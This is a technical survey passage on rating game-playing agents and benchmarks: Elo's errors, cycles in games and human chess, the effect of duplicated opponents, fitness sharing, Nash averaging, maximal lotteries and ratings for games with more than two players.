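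A pool can fail the triangle test without containing a cycle. The pool in the log-odds table above did, and Elo still ranked its agents correctly. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes pools without cycles that Elo ranks incorrectly. Suppose A wins 55% of its games against both B and C, while B wins 90% of its games against C. A usually beats both of the others and B usually beats C, so the correct order is A, B, C.

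| Result | Actual | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| B beats C | 0.90 | 0.76 |

B's Elo rating is about 63 points higher than A's. When every pair plays equally often, the agent with the higher sum of win rates always gets the higher rating, and B's sum is 1.35 to A's 1.10. B leads because it beats C so often. In pools of this form, Elo ranks B first whenever B's edge over C, measured as the win rate above 50%, is more than three times A's edge over each of its opponents.

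Agents like A may not be rare. A strategy close to a Nash equilibrium is hard to beat but often does little to exploit weak opponents, like the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors. A developer who keeps the agent with the highest Elo rating can therefore discard such an agent in favor of one that beats weak opponents more often.

To handle these pools, Bertrand and colleagues give each agent two numbers, a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. The predicted log-odds are $v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)$, so the stronger agent is always the favourite, and the two consistencies scale its advantage. The model fits the example exactly, giving A the highest strength but a consistency less than a tenth of B's.

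Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, found transitive pools that the two-number repair puts in the wrong order, and multidimensional Elo can make the same mistake. They also prove that in any transitive pool without exact ties, each agent can be given a single number so that the favourite in every pairing has the higher one. However, Elo sometimes finds the wrong numbers.

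The proposed remedy is to compress the win rates before computing Elo ratings, so that winning 90% of games counts for hardly more than winning 55%. Each agent's total then depends almost entirely on how many opponents it tends to beat, which gives the right order in a transitive pool. But the method requires knowing the favourite in every pair, including the close ones. Telling a 55% win rate from an even match with reasonable confidence takes about 400 games, and misjudging a close pair distorts the ranking as much as misjudging a lopsided one.

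### How common cycles are

Almost any complex game has enormous cycles if the agents can be strange enough. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves this with agents that encode an identity number in their opening moves. Each agent reads its opponent's number and looks up in a shared table which of them should win. The one that should lose then loses on purpose. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle through all the agents. The number of agents depends on how much information they can exchange before the game is decided. In tic-tac-toe, 47 agents can have any pattern of results, and Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ agents.

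Nobody trying to win would build such agents, so the proof does not show how often cycles arise in practice. Czarnecki and colleagues studied that in nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it where completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex, Go on two small boards, Quoridor on two sizes of board, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far each program searched and the random numbers it used. Some of the programs tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

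They then sorted each pool into levels. The top level contains the agents that have a positive probability in a Nash equilibrium of the whole pool. To find the next level, they removed those agents and computed an equilibrium of the rest, repeating this until every agent had a level. An agent that beats all the others forms a level by itself, while rock, paper and scissors share one. A level with many agents therefore indicates many cycles among agents of similar strength.

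In all nine games, the levels were small at the top, large in the middle and small again at the bottom, like a spinning top. Mediocre agents have many different styles that counter one another, whereas results among the best agents depend mostly on skill. Vadori and Savani found the same pattern in a smaller analysis of 20 AlphaStar agents. The best seven were in strict order, the next twelve belonged to one large cycle, and the last lost to all the others.

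Part of the shape comes from how the agents were chosen. The narrow bottom of the board-game pools contains programs that lose on purpose. AlphaStar's agents never tried to lose, but later agents trained to beat earlier ones that had no chance to train in response. As a result, the earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say that their StarCraft result reflects AlphaStar's training more than the game. The Go boards were also only three or four points wide.

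Some games, such as Blotto, have a different shape. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever places more troops on a field wins it. Its levels kept growing towards the top, because the best players must mix more and more ways of dividing their troops. Blotto therefore has the most cycles among its strongest agents, where a developer choosing a champion would least want them.

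### How many agents to train against

During training, an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent may only be moving around a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues tested how many opponents it takes to prevent this. They started with a population of the weakest agents in a game and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. They always chose the weakest such agent, to imitate training that improves agents in small steps.

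Small populations cycled and never reached the best agent. Above a certain size, which varied by game, populations reached it in almost every experiment. When the same procedure was run on two artificial games, a population of one was enough in the game where every result followed Elo's formula, but no population was large enough in the purely cyclic game.

A theorem in the same paper shows why a larger population helps. Suppose the population contains every agent on one level, and a new agent beats all of them. The new agent also beats any mixture of them, including the equilibrium mixture that defines the level. No agent on that level or below can beat that mixture on average, so the new agent must come from a higher level. This is not guaranteed if the population covers only part of the level.

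If most games are shaped like spinning tops, with the most cycles at middling levels of strength, variety among agents matters most in the middle of training. Agents that begin by imitating human experts, or that search ahead during play, start at a higher level, where a smaller population can cover the different strategies.

### Cycles in human chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in games between people. They used games from Lichess, a free chess site, from 2013 to 2020, and from the older Free Internet Chess Server for 2019. The databases hold over a billion games, of which they sampled 120,000 per month from Lichess. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one agent, and used the average score between two bands as the result of their match.

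Sanjaya and colleagues counted the three-way cycles through each band and also sorted the bands into levels, as Czarnecki and colleagues had done. By both measures, cycles were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, in every year and on both sites. Most players have ratings in this range, and many complain of being stuck there. They suggest that cycles are one cause, since a player at this level has to learn to answer many styles.

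The method could produce some of this pattern by itself. Neighbouring bands are almost equally strong, so luck can decide which appears to beat the other, and a few such chance results can make a cycle. When two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts, which always favours the higher band. Every cycle needs at least one result in which a lower band beats a higher one, so bands with many missing results have fewer chances to be part of a cycle. Missing results are presumably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. A band also averages over thousands of people, so a cycle among bands is not direct evidence of styles that counter one another.

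Bertrand and colleagues avoided the averaging by comparing individual players, using 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated people. Once they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournaments looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the spinning top, in which the strongest players face few cycles, but it would also fit a game with few cycles at any level, so it doesn't show whether ordinary players face more of them.

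### Good predictions and the wrong champion

Elo often predicts well, although it should predict badly if cycles are common, at least among mediocre agents. In the eight datasets of Tang and colleagues, described in the previous section, simple ratings usually predicted new games better than models that can represent cycles. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* also found that Elo reliably reduces ranking errors, though it is not always the best method.

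Whether a richer model predicts better than Elo depends largely on how much is known about each pair of agents. Bertrand and colleagues took win matrices from the spinning-top study, hid a fifth of the entries and predicted them from the rest. With so much of each matrix visible, models that can represent cycles predicted better than Elo on average, especially in Blotto and in Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game. In two games of pure random noise, the richer models' extra numbers made predictions worse. Using more of these numbers did not help in Connect Four and one size of Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why. Elo is therefore a sensible choice when most pairs have never met or when the results are mostly luck.

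Even where Elo predicts well on average, it can make errors that matter for selection, and average accuracy does not show which pairs a rating got wrong. Vadori and Savani counted how often different ratings identified the favourite in pools of 50 to 100 agents. Elo was right for 93% of pairs in tic-tac-toe, 86% in AlphaStar's pool, 84% in small-board Go and 71% in a version of Blotto. Multidimensional Elo was right for 91% to 99% of pairs, depending on the game.

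A larger version of the earlier example shows that Elo can identify the favourite in nearly every pair and still misplace the strongest agent. The pool has 99 agents whose results follow Elo's formula exactly, plus a newcomer that beats each of them 51% of the time. The newcomer is the only agent that no other agent tends to beat, but Elo places it near the middle of the table because it wins just over half of its games. Elo therefore picks the wrong favourite when the newcomer plays the agents rated above it. These matches account for at most about 50 of the pool's 4,950 pairs, so Elo still identifies the favourite in 99% of pairs.

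The agent with the highest Elo rating would win more games against this pool than the newcomer would, so it is the better choice if future opponents resemble the pool. The newcomer is better if future opponents resemble the pool's strongest agents, or if an opponent can choose which agent to play.

When the top agents form a cycle, any champion will usually lose to one of the others, and replacing ratings with direct matches does not help. AlphaGo Zero's 55% promotion rule, applied to the three Go programs above, would replace the policy version with the value version, the value version with Zen, and Zen with the policy version, returning the developer to the original program after three promotions.

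## How duplicated opponents change a rating

Rock, paper and scissors have the same Elo rating only because each is in the pool once. If a second scissors player joins, rock has two opponents that it always beats and one that it always loses to. Rock then wins more games than any other player and gets the highest rating, although it plays the same way as before.

### Clones and near-clones

The two scissors-players are clones, meaning they have the same results against every opponent. Even two networks with different designs are clones if they win equally often against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that inspecting two agents' parameters doesn't show whether they really differ.

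A rating method has clone invariance if adding copies of an agent leaves all existing ratings unchanged. *Deviation Ratings* also requires each copy to get the same rating as the original, and notes that voting theorists study the property as "independence of clones". Neither Elo nor a plain average of results has clone invariance.

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) use "clones" for both exact duplicates and near-duplicates, whose results are similar but not identical. Their condition, clone consistency, is that near-duplicates should not change the ranking. They expect near-duplicates to appear whenever developers test variations on a design, as well as when someone adds them on purpose.

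Training produces many near-clones. Successive checkpoints are separated by only a little training. A run also keeps saving checkpoints after the agent stops improving, so a long plateau fills the pool with agents that play alike. In population-based training, each new copy starts close to its original. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies can cause problems when Elo guides population-based training.

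### A second copy in a cycle

The main example starts with a cycle of three agents. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 99% win rate, or log-odds of 4.6. Each agent has one result of +4.6 and one of −4.6, so all three average zero. The example then adds a second copy of C.

| | A | B | First C | Second C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
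| **First C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now looks best, but only because the pool contains its victim twice. A looks worst because the pool contains the agent that beats it twice. Copying B instead would put A on top, and copying A would put C on top, so whoever chooses which agent to copy also chooses the leader. (Nash averaging gives all four agents zero.)

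Elo ratings move in the same direction as these averages, but less. B settles about 90 points above the two Cs and A about 90 below them. Elo then predicts that B has a 74% chance of beating A, although A wins 99% of their games. With ten Cs, the gap between B and A grows from 180 points to about 735, and B's predicted chance of beating A rises to almost 99%.

Balduzzi and colleagues also give a version with 90% win rates and report Elo ratings of +63 for B and −63 for A. Their condition for where ratings settle gives about +72 and −72, so perhaps the published ratings had not quite converged.

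Duplicates can distort absolute scores too. In another example from the same paper, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order. But people choose the tasks in a benchmark and can at least look for duplicates, whereas a training run adds opponents to its pool automatically.

### Ten copies without a cycle

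Duplicates can also distort Elo's predictions in a pool with a clear order. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. The table shows the Elo ratings that result when every pair plays equally often.

| Result | Actual | Elo with one B | Elo with ten Bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| B beats C | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
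| A beats C | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

For ten copies, Lanctot and colleagues report a gap of 98 points between A and C and a predicted win rate of 0.631. These figures disagree slightly, but by more than rounding can explain. Under Elo's formula, a 98-point gap gives a win rate of 0.637, and a win rate of 0.631 corresponds to a gap of 93 points. Solving for the settled ratings gives a gap of 88 points and the win rate of 0.62 shown in the table. By any of these figures, Elo underestimates A's chance against C by more than a quarter.

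Facing ten copies of B is the same for A and C as playing B ten times as often. With one B, Elo's predictions miss each result by 0.12. With ten, 20 of the 21 pairings between different agents involve a B, so the ratings fit those results closely and the match between A and C has little effect on them. As the number of copies grows, the prediction for that match would fall towards 57%, the value implied by the results against B alone.

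When the nine extra Bs are added, the error for A against C more than doubles, but the average error over pairings between different agents falls from 0.12 to 0.04. A developer who checks only average accuracy would miss the increase.

### Wrong predictions and wrong orders

Duplicating an opponent doesn't change the ratings in a pool that fits Elo exactly. In the transitive table of the first section, A is about 400 points above B, and B is about 400 above C. Adding ten copies of C would not change those gaps. B's average win rate would rise from 50% to 84%, but its predicted win rate would rise by the same amount. Beating the same weak opponent repeatedly therefore doesn't raise an Elo rating if the ratings already predict those wins.

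The same reasoning shows that copying an agent changes the ratings whenever Elo mispredicts any of that agent's results, and every pool that doesn't fit Elo contains such agents. Suppose a clone joins with the same rating as its original. Each agent's actual total grows by its result against the clone, and its predicted total grows by the prediction for that result. If these increases are equal for every agent, the totals still match and no rating changes; otherwise, the ratings must change.

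Duplicating opponents can change agents' ratings without changing their order. In the pool of Lanctot and colleagues, A does better than B against every opponent, and B does better than C in the same way. When every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks agents by their total wins, so copying opponents cannot reverse this order. Copying can reverse the order of two agents only if each does better than the other against at least one opponent. In that case, copying the right opponent enough times will put either agent ahead.

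Duplicating an opponent can reverse a ranking even when no cycle exists among the agents. In a pool of the kind Bertrand and colleagues studied, A wins 60% of its games against both B and C, and B wins 75% of its games against C. With one C, A's win rates add up to 1.20 and B's to 1.15, so A leads by about 12 Elo points. With two Cs, the totals are 1.80 for A and 1.90 for B, so B leads by nearly 20 points, even though A is still the favourite against every other agent in the pool.

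Playing more matches fixes neither problem, because duplicates change the values the ratings converge to, and the calculations above already use the true win rates. TrueSkill has the same weakness, and more matches would also shrink its uncertainty about a misrated agent, making the wrong rating look more reliable.

Lanctot and colleagues note that multidimensional Elo can also be manipulated with copies. Developers could delete duplicates by hand, but with near-clones they would have to decide how similar two agents must be before one is removed.

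### A test with random copies

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* includes a simulation of how near-clones affect rankings in a pool that was not designed to show the effect. It starts with eight agents whose true order is known. Each round picks a task and two agents at random, and the higher score counts as a win. The simulation then adds eight near-clones of randomly chosen agents and measures how well each method still orders the original eight.

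The ranking error, averaged over 10,000 rounds, rose from 0.006 to 0.009 for Elo fitted to all the results so far. For the top three agents alone, it rose from 0.009 to 0.017. These errors are still small on a scale from 0 to 1, and Elo remained among the more accurate methods.

The clones probably caused only part of that rise. Doubling the number of agents halves the number of games each one plays in 10,000 rounds, which would increase the error anyway. A simpler method in the same simulation ranks agents by their average score on the tasks. Copies of other agents cannot affect that average, yet the method's error also rose, from 0.002 to 0.003 for all eight agents and from 0.003 to 0.005 for the top three.

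But random copying is a mild test, because it duplicates strong and weak agents alike, so the copies' effects partly cancel out. Population-based training, by contrast, copies the agents that are currently winning, and checkpoints accumulate wherever training slows down. The simulation suggests that a few scattered duplicates are harmless in a pool with a clear order, but this may not hold in a pool where most agents descend from one successful ancestor.

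### Dividing the credit for a win

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs by copying and altering the better ones, were already working on a related problem in the 1990s. Rosin and Belew (1997) proposed competitive fitness sharing, in which all the agents that beat an opponent divide the credit for beating it. If $W_i$ is the set of opponents that agent i beats, and $N_j$ is the number of agents that beat opponent j, then agent i's score is

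$$F_i = \sum_{j \in W_i} \frac{1}{N_j}$$

Fitness sharing and two other techniques were tested on Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. According to Hester's lecture slides, one population contained the programs to improve and a second contained the opponents that tested them. Hester raises the case of a new program that beats an opponent no earlier program could beat. Under fitness sharing, the new program gets all the credit for that win.

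Suppose four near-clones all beat opponents X and Y, and a fifth program beats only Z, which the others lose to. If each win is worth one point, the near-clones score 2 each and the fifth program scores 1. With shared credit, the programs that beat an opponent split one point equally, so each near-clone gets ¼ for X and ¼ for Y, or ½ in total, while the fifth program still gets 1. The fifth program now has the highest score, so its rare skill survives into the next generation instead of being displaced by more near-clones.

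The four-agent cycle shows a problem that fitness sharing does not solve. In this example, an agent counts as beating any opponent it tends to beat, and the two Cs earn nothing from playing each other because they are evenly matched.

| | Wins with one C | Wins with two Cs | Shared credit with two Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Each C** | 1 | 1 | ½ |

In this pool, fitness sharing stops C from benefiting from being copied, but it increases B's undeserved lead. The two Cs divide the credit for beating A, so together they get the same credit as the single C did before. B is the only agent that beats the Cs, so it gets full credit for each. This gives B 50% of all the credit in the pool, compared with 40% when counting plain wins and a third before C was copied.

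Fitness sharing is also unsuitable for naming a champion, because an agent's score falls when someone copies it, even though it plays no worse. Fitness sharing works better for keeping variety among the parents of the next generation. In *Resource Sharing and Coevolution in Evolving Cellular Automata*, Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield used a similar rule that gave programs more credit for solving problems that few others solved.

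Sharing credit also doesn't help when an opponent is so strong that no agent beats it, because there is no credit to share. If every opponent is that strong, all the agents score zero and there is no basis for selecting among them. *Caring versus Sharing* compared credit sharing with a method that makes opponents less ruthless, and found that the two have significantly different effects.

Another of Rosin and Belew's techniques, shared sampling, chooses a strong and varied set of opponents. A set with only one C would give B no extra credit. Counting each of the two Cs as half an opponent would also work, and would bring all the averages in the four-agent matrix back to zero. Someone would first have to notice that the two Cs are the same, or use a method such as Nash averaging, which finds the right weights from the results alone.

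## Nash averaging

Nash averaging scores each agent by its average log-odds of winning against a particular mixture of the agents in the pool. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each move is a choice of agent. If someone adds a copy of an agent to the pool, the two copies share the original's weight, so nobody has to look for duplicates.

### A game whose moves are agents

The method starts from the matrix of log-odds. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents. If the first player picks agent i with probability $p_i$, the second picks agent j with probability $q_j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the log-odds of i against j, then the first player's payoff is

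$$\sum_i \sum_j p_i A_{ij} q_j$$

The second player's payoff is the negative of the first player's, so the game is zero-sum. Both players choose from the same pool, so neither has an advantage and the value of the game is zero. An equilibrium mixture is one that no agent beats on average.

In the previous section's pool, A beats B, B beats two identical Cs, and both Cs beat A, all with log-odds of 4.6. Against a mixture with weight $a$ on A, $b$ on B and $c$ on the two Cs together, A averages $4.6(b - c)$, B averages $4.6(c - a)$ and each C averages $4.6(a - b)$. None of these can be positive in an equilibrium, so $b \le c$, $c \le a$ and $a \le b$, which means all three weights are a third. Any division of that third between the two Cs gives an equilibrium.

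Nash averaging chooses the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, which is the most evenly spread one. Giving the whole third to one C yields an entropy of 1.10, while dividing it equally between the two Cs yields 1.33. Nash averaging therefore puts one third on each of A and B and one sixth on each C.

The last step scores every agent against that mixture. A gains 4.6 × 1/3 from B and loses 4.6 × 1/6 to each C, for a total of zero. B and the Cs also score zero. A plain average of the same matrix put B 2.3 above A.

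Only one equilibrium of a zero-sum game can have the greatest entropy. If two different equilibria tied for it, their average would have higher entropy than either. That average would also be an equilibrium, because any blend of two equilibria in a zero-sum game is one, so the tied equilibria could not have had the greatest entropy.

Standard linear-programming software finds an equilibrium quickly, but unlike Elo, the method needs a result for every pair of agents.

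### What a copy can change

Playing against a mixture of an agent and its clone is the same as playing against the agent alone. So when a clone joins the pool, splitting the original's weight between the two in any proportion gives an equilibrium, and every agent does as well against it as before. Balduzzi and colleagues prove this and its converse, that adding the clones' weights together gives an equilibrium of the smaller pool. If the original pool had only one equilibrium, adding a clone therefore can't change any score.

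They claim to prove the same for every pool, but the proof has a gap when there are several equilibria. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, A beats C with log-odds of 1 (73% of games) and B beats C with log-odds of 3 (95%). Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. The most even one gives them half each, and C scores −2. If a second copy of B joins, the most even equilibrium gives A and each B a third, so B's total share rises from a half to two thirds and C's score falls to −2.33.

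An agent with positive weight in at least one equilibrium scores zero against every equilibrium, so adding a copy can't remove an agent from the top rank and can only change the scores of lower-ranked agents. The problem also requires an exact tie or a similar coincidence, which is unlikely among win rates measured over many games.

### Only the strongest opponents count

In a pool that fits Elo exactly, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the top-rated agent. In the transitive table of the first section, A scores 0, B −2.3 and C −4.6. These scores are each agent's Elo difference from A, in log-odds, so Nash averaging gives the same information as Elo here.

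Elo and Nash averaging differ when the agents have a clear order but their win rates don't fit the Elo model. In the example from Bertrand and colleagues, A wins 55% of its games against both B and C, and B wins 90% against C. Elo puts B first. Nash averaging correctly puts A first, because nobody tends to beat it. But B and C both score −0.2, even though B usually beats C, because Nash averaging gives all the weight to A and both do equally badly against A.

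The earlier example, in which a newcomer beats each of 99 agents 51% of the time, is more extreme. Without the newcomer, the 99 agents' scores differ by their Elo gaps. Once it joins, it gets all the weight, and each of the other 99 scores −0.04, from the strongest to the weakest. A developer who wanted the 20 best agents as parents could not use these scores to choose the other 19. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from an even match also takes about 10,000 games, so luck could easily make another agent look like such a newcomer or hide a real one.

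### A small change in one result

Most pools of agents have both a cycle and some order. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which a parameter, $\varepsilon$, sets the balance between the two. The log-odds are $1 + \varepsilon$ for A against B, $1 + \varepsilon$ for B against C, and $1 - 2\varepsilon$ for C against A. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, this is rock-paper-scissors. As $\varepsilon$ grows, A gets stronger, and at $\varepsilon = ½$ its match with C is even.

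In a cycle of three, each agent's equilibrium weight is proportional to the log-odds between the other two. The weights are therefore $(1+\varepsilon)/3$ for A, $(1-2\varepsilon)/3$ for B and $(1+\varepsilon)/3$ for C, and all three agents score zero. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds ½, A beats both others and receives all the weight.

| | Weight at ε = 0.49 | Score at ε = 0.49 | Weight at ε = 0.51 | Score at ε = 0.51 |
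|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 49.7% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| **B** | 0.7% | 0 | 0% | −1.51 |
| **C** | 49.7% | 0 | 0% | −0.02 |

Between the two cases, C's win rate against A falls from 50.5% to 49.5%, and the other win rates hardly change. Yet this moves B from a tie for first place to a clear last. After 400 games between A and C, the measured win rate is typically off by 2.5 percentage points, so which column the developer sees depends on chance. Telling the two cases apart with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 games.

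The theorem's guarantee about noise covers the mixture but not the scores. If no entry in the measured matrix is wrong by more than some amount, no agent can beat the measured equilibrium by more than that amount on average. The two matrices above differ by at most 0.04, so a developer who fields the mixture from the wrong one loses little, but the guarantee doesn't cover a developer who deletes the lowest-scoring agent. Balduzzi and colleagues call this continuity property "quite weak" and mention a smoother approximation to the equilibrium that would be more stable but isn't clone invariant.

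### Ties at zero

The top score is always zero, as in every example so far. The equilibrium mixture averages zero against itself, and no agent scores above zero against it, so every agent with positive weight must score exactly zero. Nash averaging therefore gives a single winner only when one agent takes all the weight. When the strongest agents form a cycle, they all tie. The tie is a fair description of the pool, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one agent to release.

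Equilibrium weight is a poor way to break such ties, as the cycle of three Go programs described earlier shows. AlphaGo's value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. A 100% win rate has no finite log-odds, so suppose the policy version beat Zen 99% of the time. The equilibrium then puts 79% of its weight on the value version, 14% on Zen and 7% on the policy version.

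The value version has so much weight because the policy version heavily defeated Zen, in a match the value version didn't play. Treating that perfect record as a 99.9% win probability instead raises the value version's share to 85%, although its own results are the same.

Weight is also sensitive to clones. In the pool with two Cs, each C has half the weight that a single C would have, but the same score. Suppose the second C is instead a later checkpoint that does better than the first by 0.02 in log-odds against A and B, and also beats the first by 0.02. The later checkpoint then gets the entire third of the weight and the first C gets none, although the first C's score falls only from 0 to −0.02. A developer who kept agents in proportion to their weight would discard the first C, even though it is almost as good as the later checkpoint.

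When log-odds are the payoff, a supposedly unbeatable mixture can still lose most of its games against one program. In the Go example, Zen's average log-odds against the 79–14–7 mixture are zero, but Zen wins 54% of the games. Using the win rate minus ½ as the payoff fixes this. The weights become 62.5% for the value version, 25% for Zen and 12.5% for the policy version, and each program then wins exactly half its games against the mixture. This payoff also works when a program has a perfect record.

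### Humans tied for first at Atari

Nash averaging can also score agents on tasks. One player chooses a mixture of agents to get a high score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to keep the score low. An agent's Nash average is its score on the hardest mixture of tasks.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark made of Atari video games. They took published scores on 54 games for 20 agents, including human players and a program that acted at random, and rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Humans had a plain average of 0.470, behind seven of the programs, the best of which averaged 0.755. Under Nash averaging, humans tied for first with four programs at 0.354.

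They conclude that programs had seemed better than humans because the benchmark has many games that suit current programs and few that test specifically human skills. The tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five games had any weight: Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. The average agent scored less than 0.08 on both Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that does well on games where nearly all others fail can tie for first almost regardless of its other results.

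In an invented example, program X scores 1 on nine tasks and 0 on a tenth, while program Y scores 0.1 on the nine and 1 on the tenth. X averages 0.90 and Y averages 0.19, but both score 0.53 on the hardest mixture of tasks, which puts about 53% of its weight on the nine tasks combined and 47% on the tenth.

The tie is reasonable if the nine tasks are nearly the same, since the tasks then cover only two skills and X lacks one of them, but it is absurd if the nine tasks test nine different skills. Nash averaging gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the scores. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect differences between tasks that don't affect how the tested agents perform.

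The Atari figures also come from a solver that finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the most even one, so the published weights may differ from those the full method would give.

### Three objections

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging chooses its tasks adversarially and ignores most of the data. When they ran it on eight Atari programs, it gave all the weight to four of the 54 games. Rainbow tied with three other programs under Nash averaging, but came first under all nine voting methods they tried.

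On AgentBench, a benchmark of eight practical tasks for language models, GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping. The equilibrium put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks. Under this weighting, GPT-4 tied for first with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They also object that Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks. On raw Atari scores, the task player would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000 because of how the game is scored. Rescaling each game avoids this, but the equilibrium then depends on which scale is chosen.

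Finally, they object that the result can depend heavily on which agents are included. When they added human players and a random program to the eight agents, humans joined the tie for first and one of the four agents previously tied there dropped out. Breakout was the only game that had weight both before and after the change. The voting methods kept the original eight agents in almost the same order. Part of the shift under Nash averaging may come from the rescaling, since adding a very weak or very strong agent changes a game's lowest or highest score and therefore every agent's rescaled score.

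These objections matter less when agents play each other. Log-odds mean the same thing for every pair, so they need no rescaling. An adversarial choice of opponent is also realistic, since a rival who knows the pool can pick whichever agent is hardest to beat, whereas nobody chooses shopping tasks to lower GPT-4's score. Scores still depend on the pool, as the newcomer with a 51% win rate shows, but only strong agents affect them. Adding an agent that loses to the equilibrium mixture doesn't change any other agent's score.

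Balduzzi and colleagues describe several drawbacks of Nash averaging. The method is only as good as its data and works best with a varied set of agents and tasks. It takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to weight the tasks differently. They also call Nash "a harsh master" and doubt that its adversarial view suits choosing training tasks automatically.

"Re-evaluating Evaluation" argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because nobody has to curate the data. With an ordinary average, someone must decide which agents and tasks are redundant, and each decision can favour some agents over others. With Nash averaging, a developer can include everything available, and easy tasks and weak agents don't bias the result. This is a good argument for a pool of thousands of automatically saved checkpoints, but it is less convincing for a benchmark of eight deliberately chosen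 tasks.

### Counting votes instead of scores

Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries, a voting method from the 1960s, as a replacement. Each task is treated as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores on it. For each pair of agents, the margin is the number of tasks that rank the first higher minus the number that rank the second higher. These margins replace the log-odds in the two-player game, and the equilibrium mixture is the maximal lottery.

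In the invented case above, nine tasks favour X and one favours Y, so X has a margin of eight and gets all the weight. Only the order of scores within a task matters, so raw scores are enough, and every task counts equally. The drawback is that the method ignores the size of a lead, so the result would be the same if Y lost each of the nine tasks narrowly.

To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the agents with positive weight, solve the game for the rest, and repeat, much as Czarnecki and colleagues did to sort their pools into levels. On AgentBench, this procedure sorted 25 language models into 17 levels. The first six levels each held one model, with GPT-4 at the top. The seventh held two, ChatGLM and a version of Google's Bison, with 56% and 43% of the weight.

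Maximal lotteries protect against copied agents but not copied tasks. Nine more copies of the tenth task would make Y the winner by ten votes to nine. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a user can give an important task more weight by counting it several times. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that protecting against only one kind of copying isn't enough for sites such as Chatbot Arena, where anybody can submit the same prompt as often as they like.

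Alpha-Rank rates an agent by a probability instead of a payoff. *Deviation Ratings* explains that alpha-Rank defines a process that keeps moving between strategies, and that an agent's rating is the share of time the process spends on it in the long run. These shares can differ between agents that Nash averaging would leave tied. Lanctot and colleagues note that other researchers who used alpha-Rank to score agents on tasks still had to make the tasks' scores comparable.

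### More than two players

Nash averaging is only defined for two-player zero-sum games. In other games, there may be many equilibria that give different ratings. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and the value of a car with its steering wheel on the left depends on which one a country has chosen. Equilibria are also much harder to compute in these games.

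Taking the equilibrium with the greatest entropy doesn't solve the problem, because outside zero-sum games, adding clones can change the result. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −12.

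There are three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 11/12, and this equilibrium has the greatest entropy because only it involves chance. If each driver gains a second, identical way of going straight, a driver who always goes straight can choose between the two at random, which adds entropy without changing the outcome. The total entropy of each of the first two equilibria then rises from 0 to 0.693, while that of the third rises only from 0.574 to 0.689. The greatest-entropy rule therefore no longer selects the third equilibrium, and the ratings change.

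*Deviation Ratings* avoids having to pick an equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator draws a combination of strategies for all the players from a known distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead of following the coordinator. Suppose $\sigma(s)$ is the probability of drawing combination $s$, and $G(s)$ is a player's payoff from it. The player's expected gain from always using strategy $x$ is

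$$\delta(x) = \sum_s \sigma(s)\,[G(x, s_{others}) - G(s)]$$

where $s_{others}$ is what the other players do in combination $s$. This gain is never positive in an equilibrium, and it becomes the strategy's rating.

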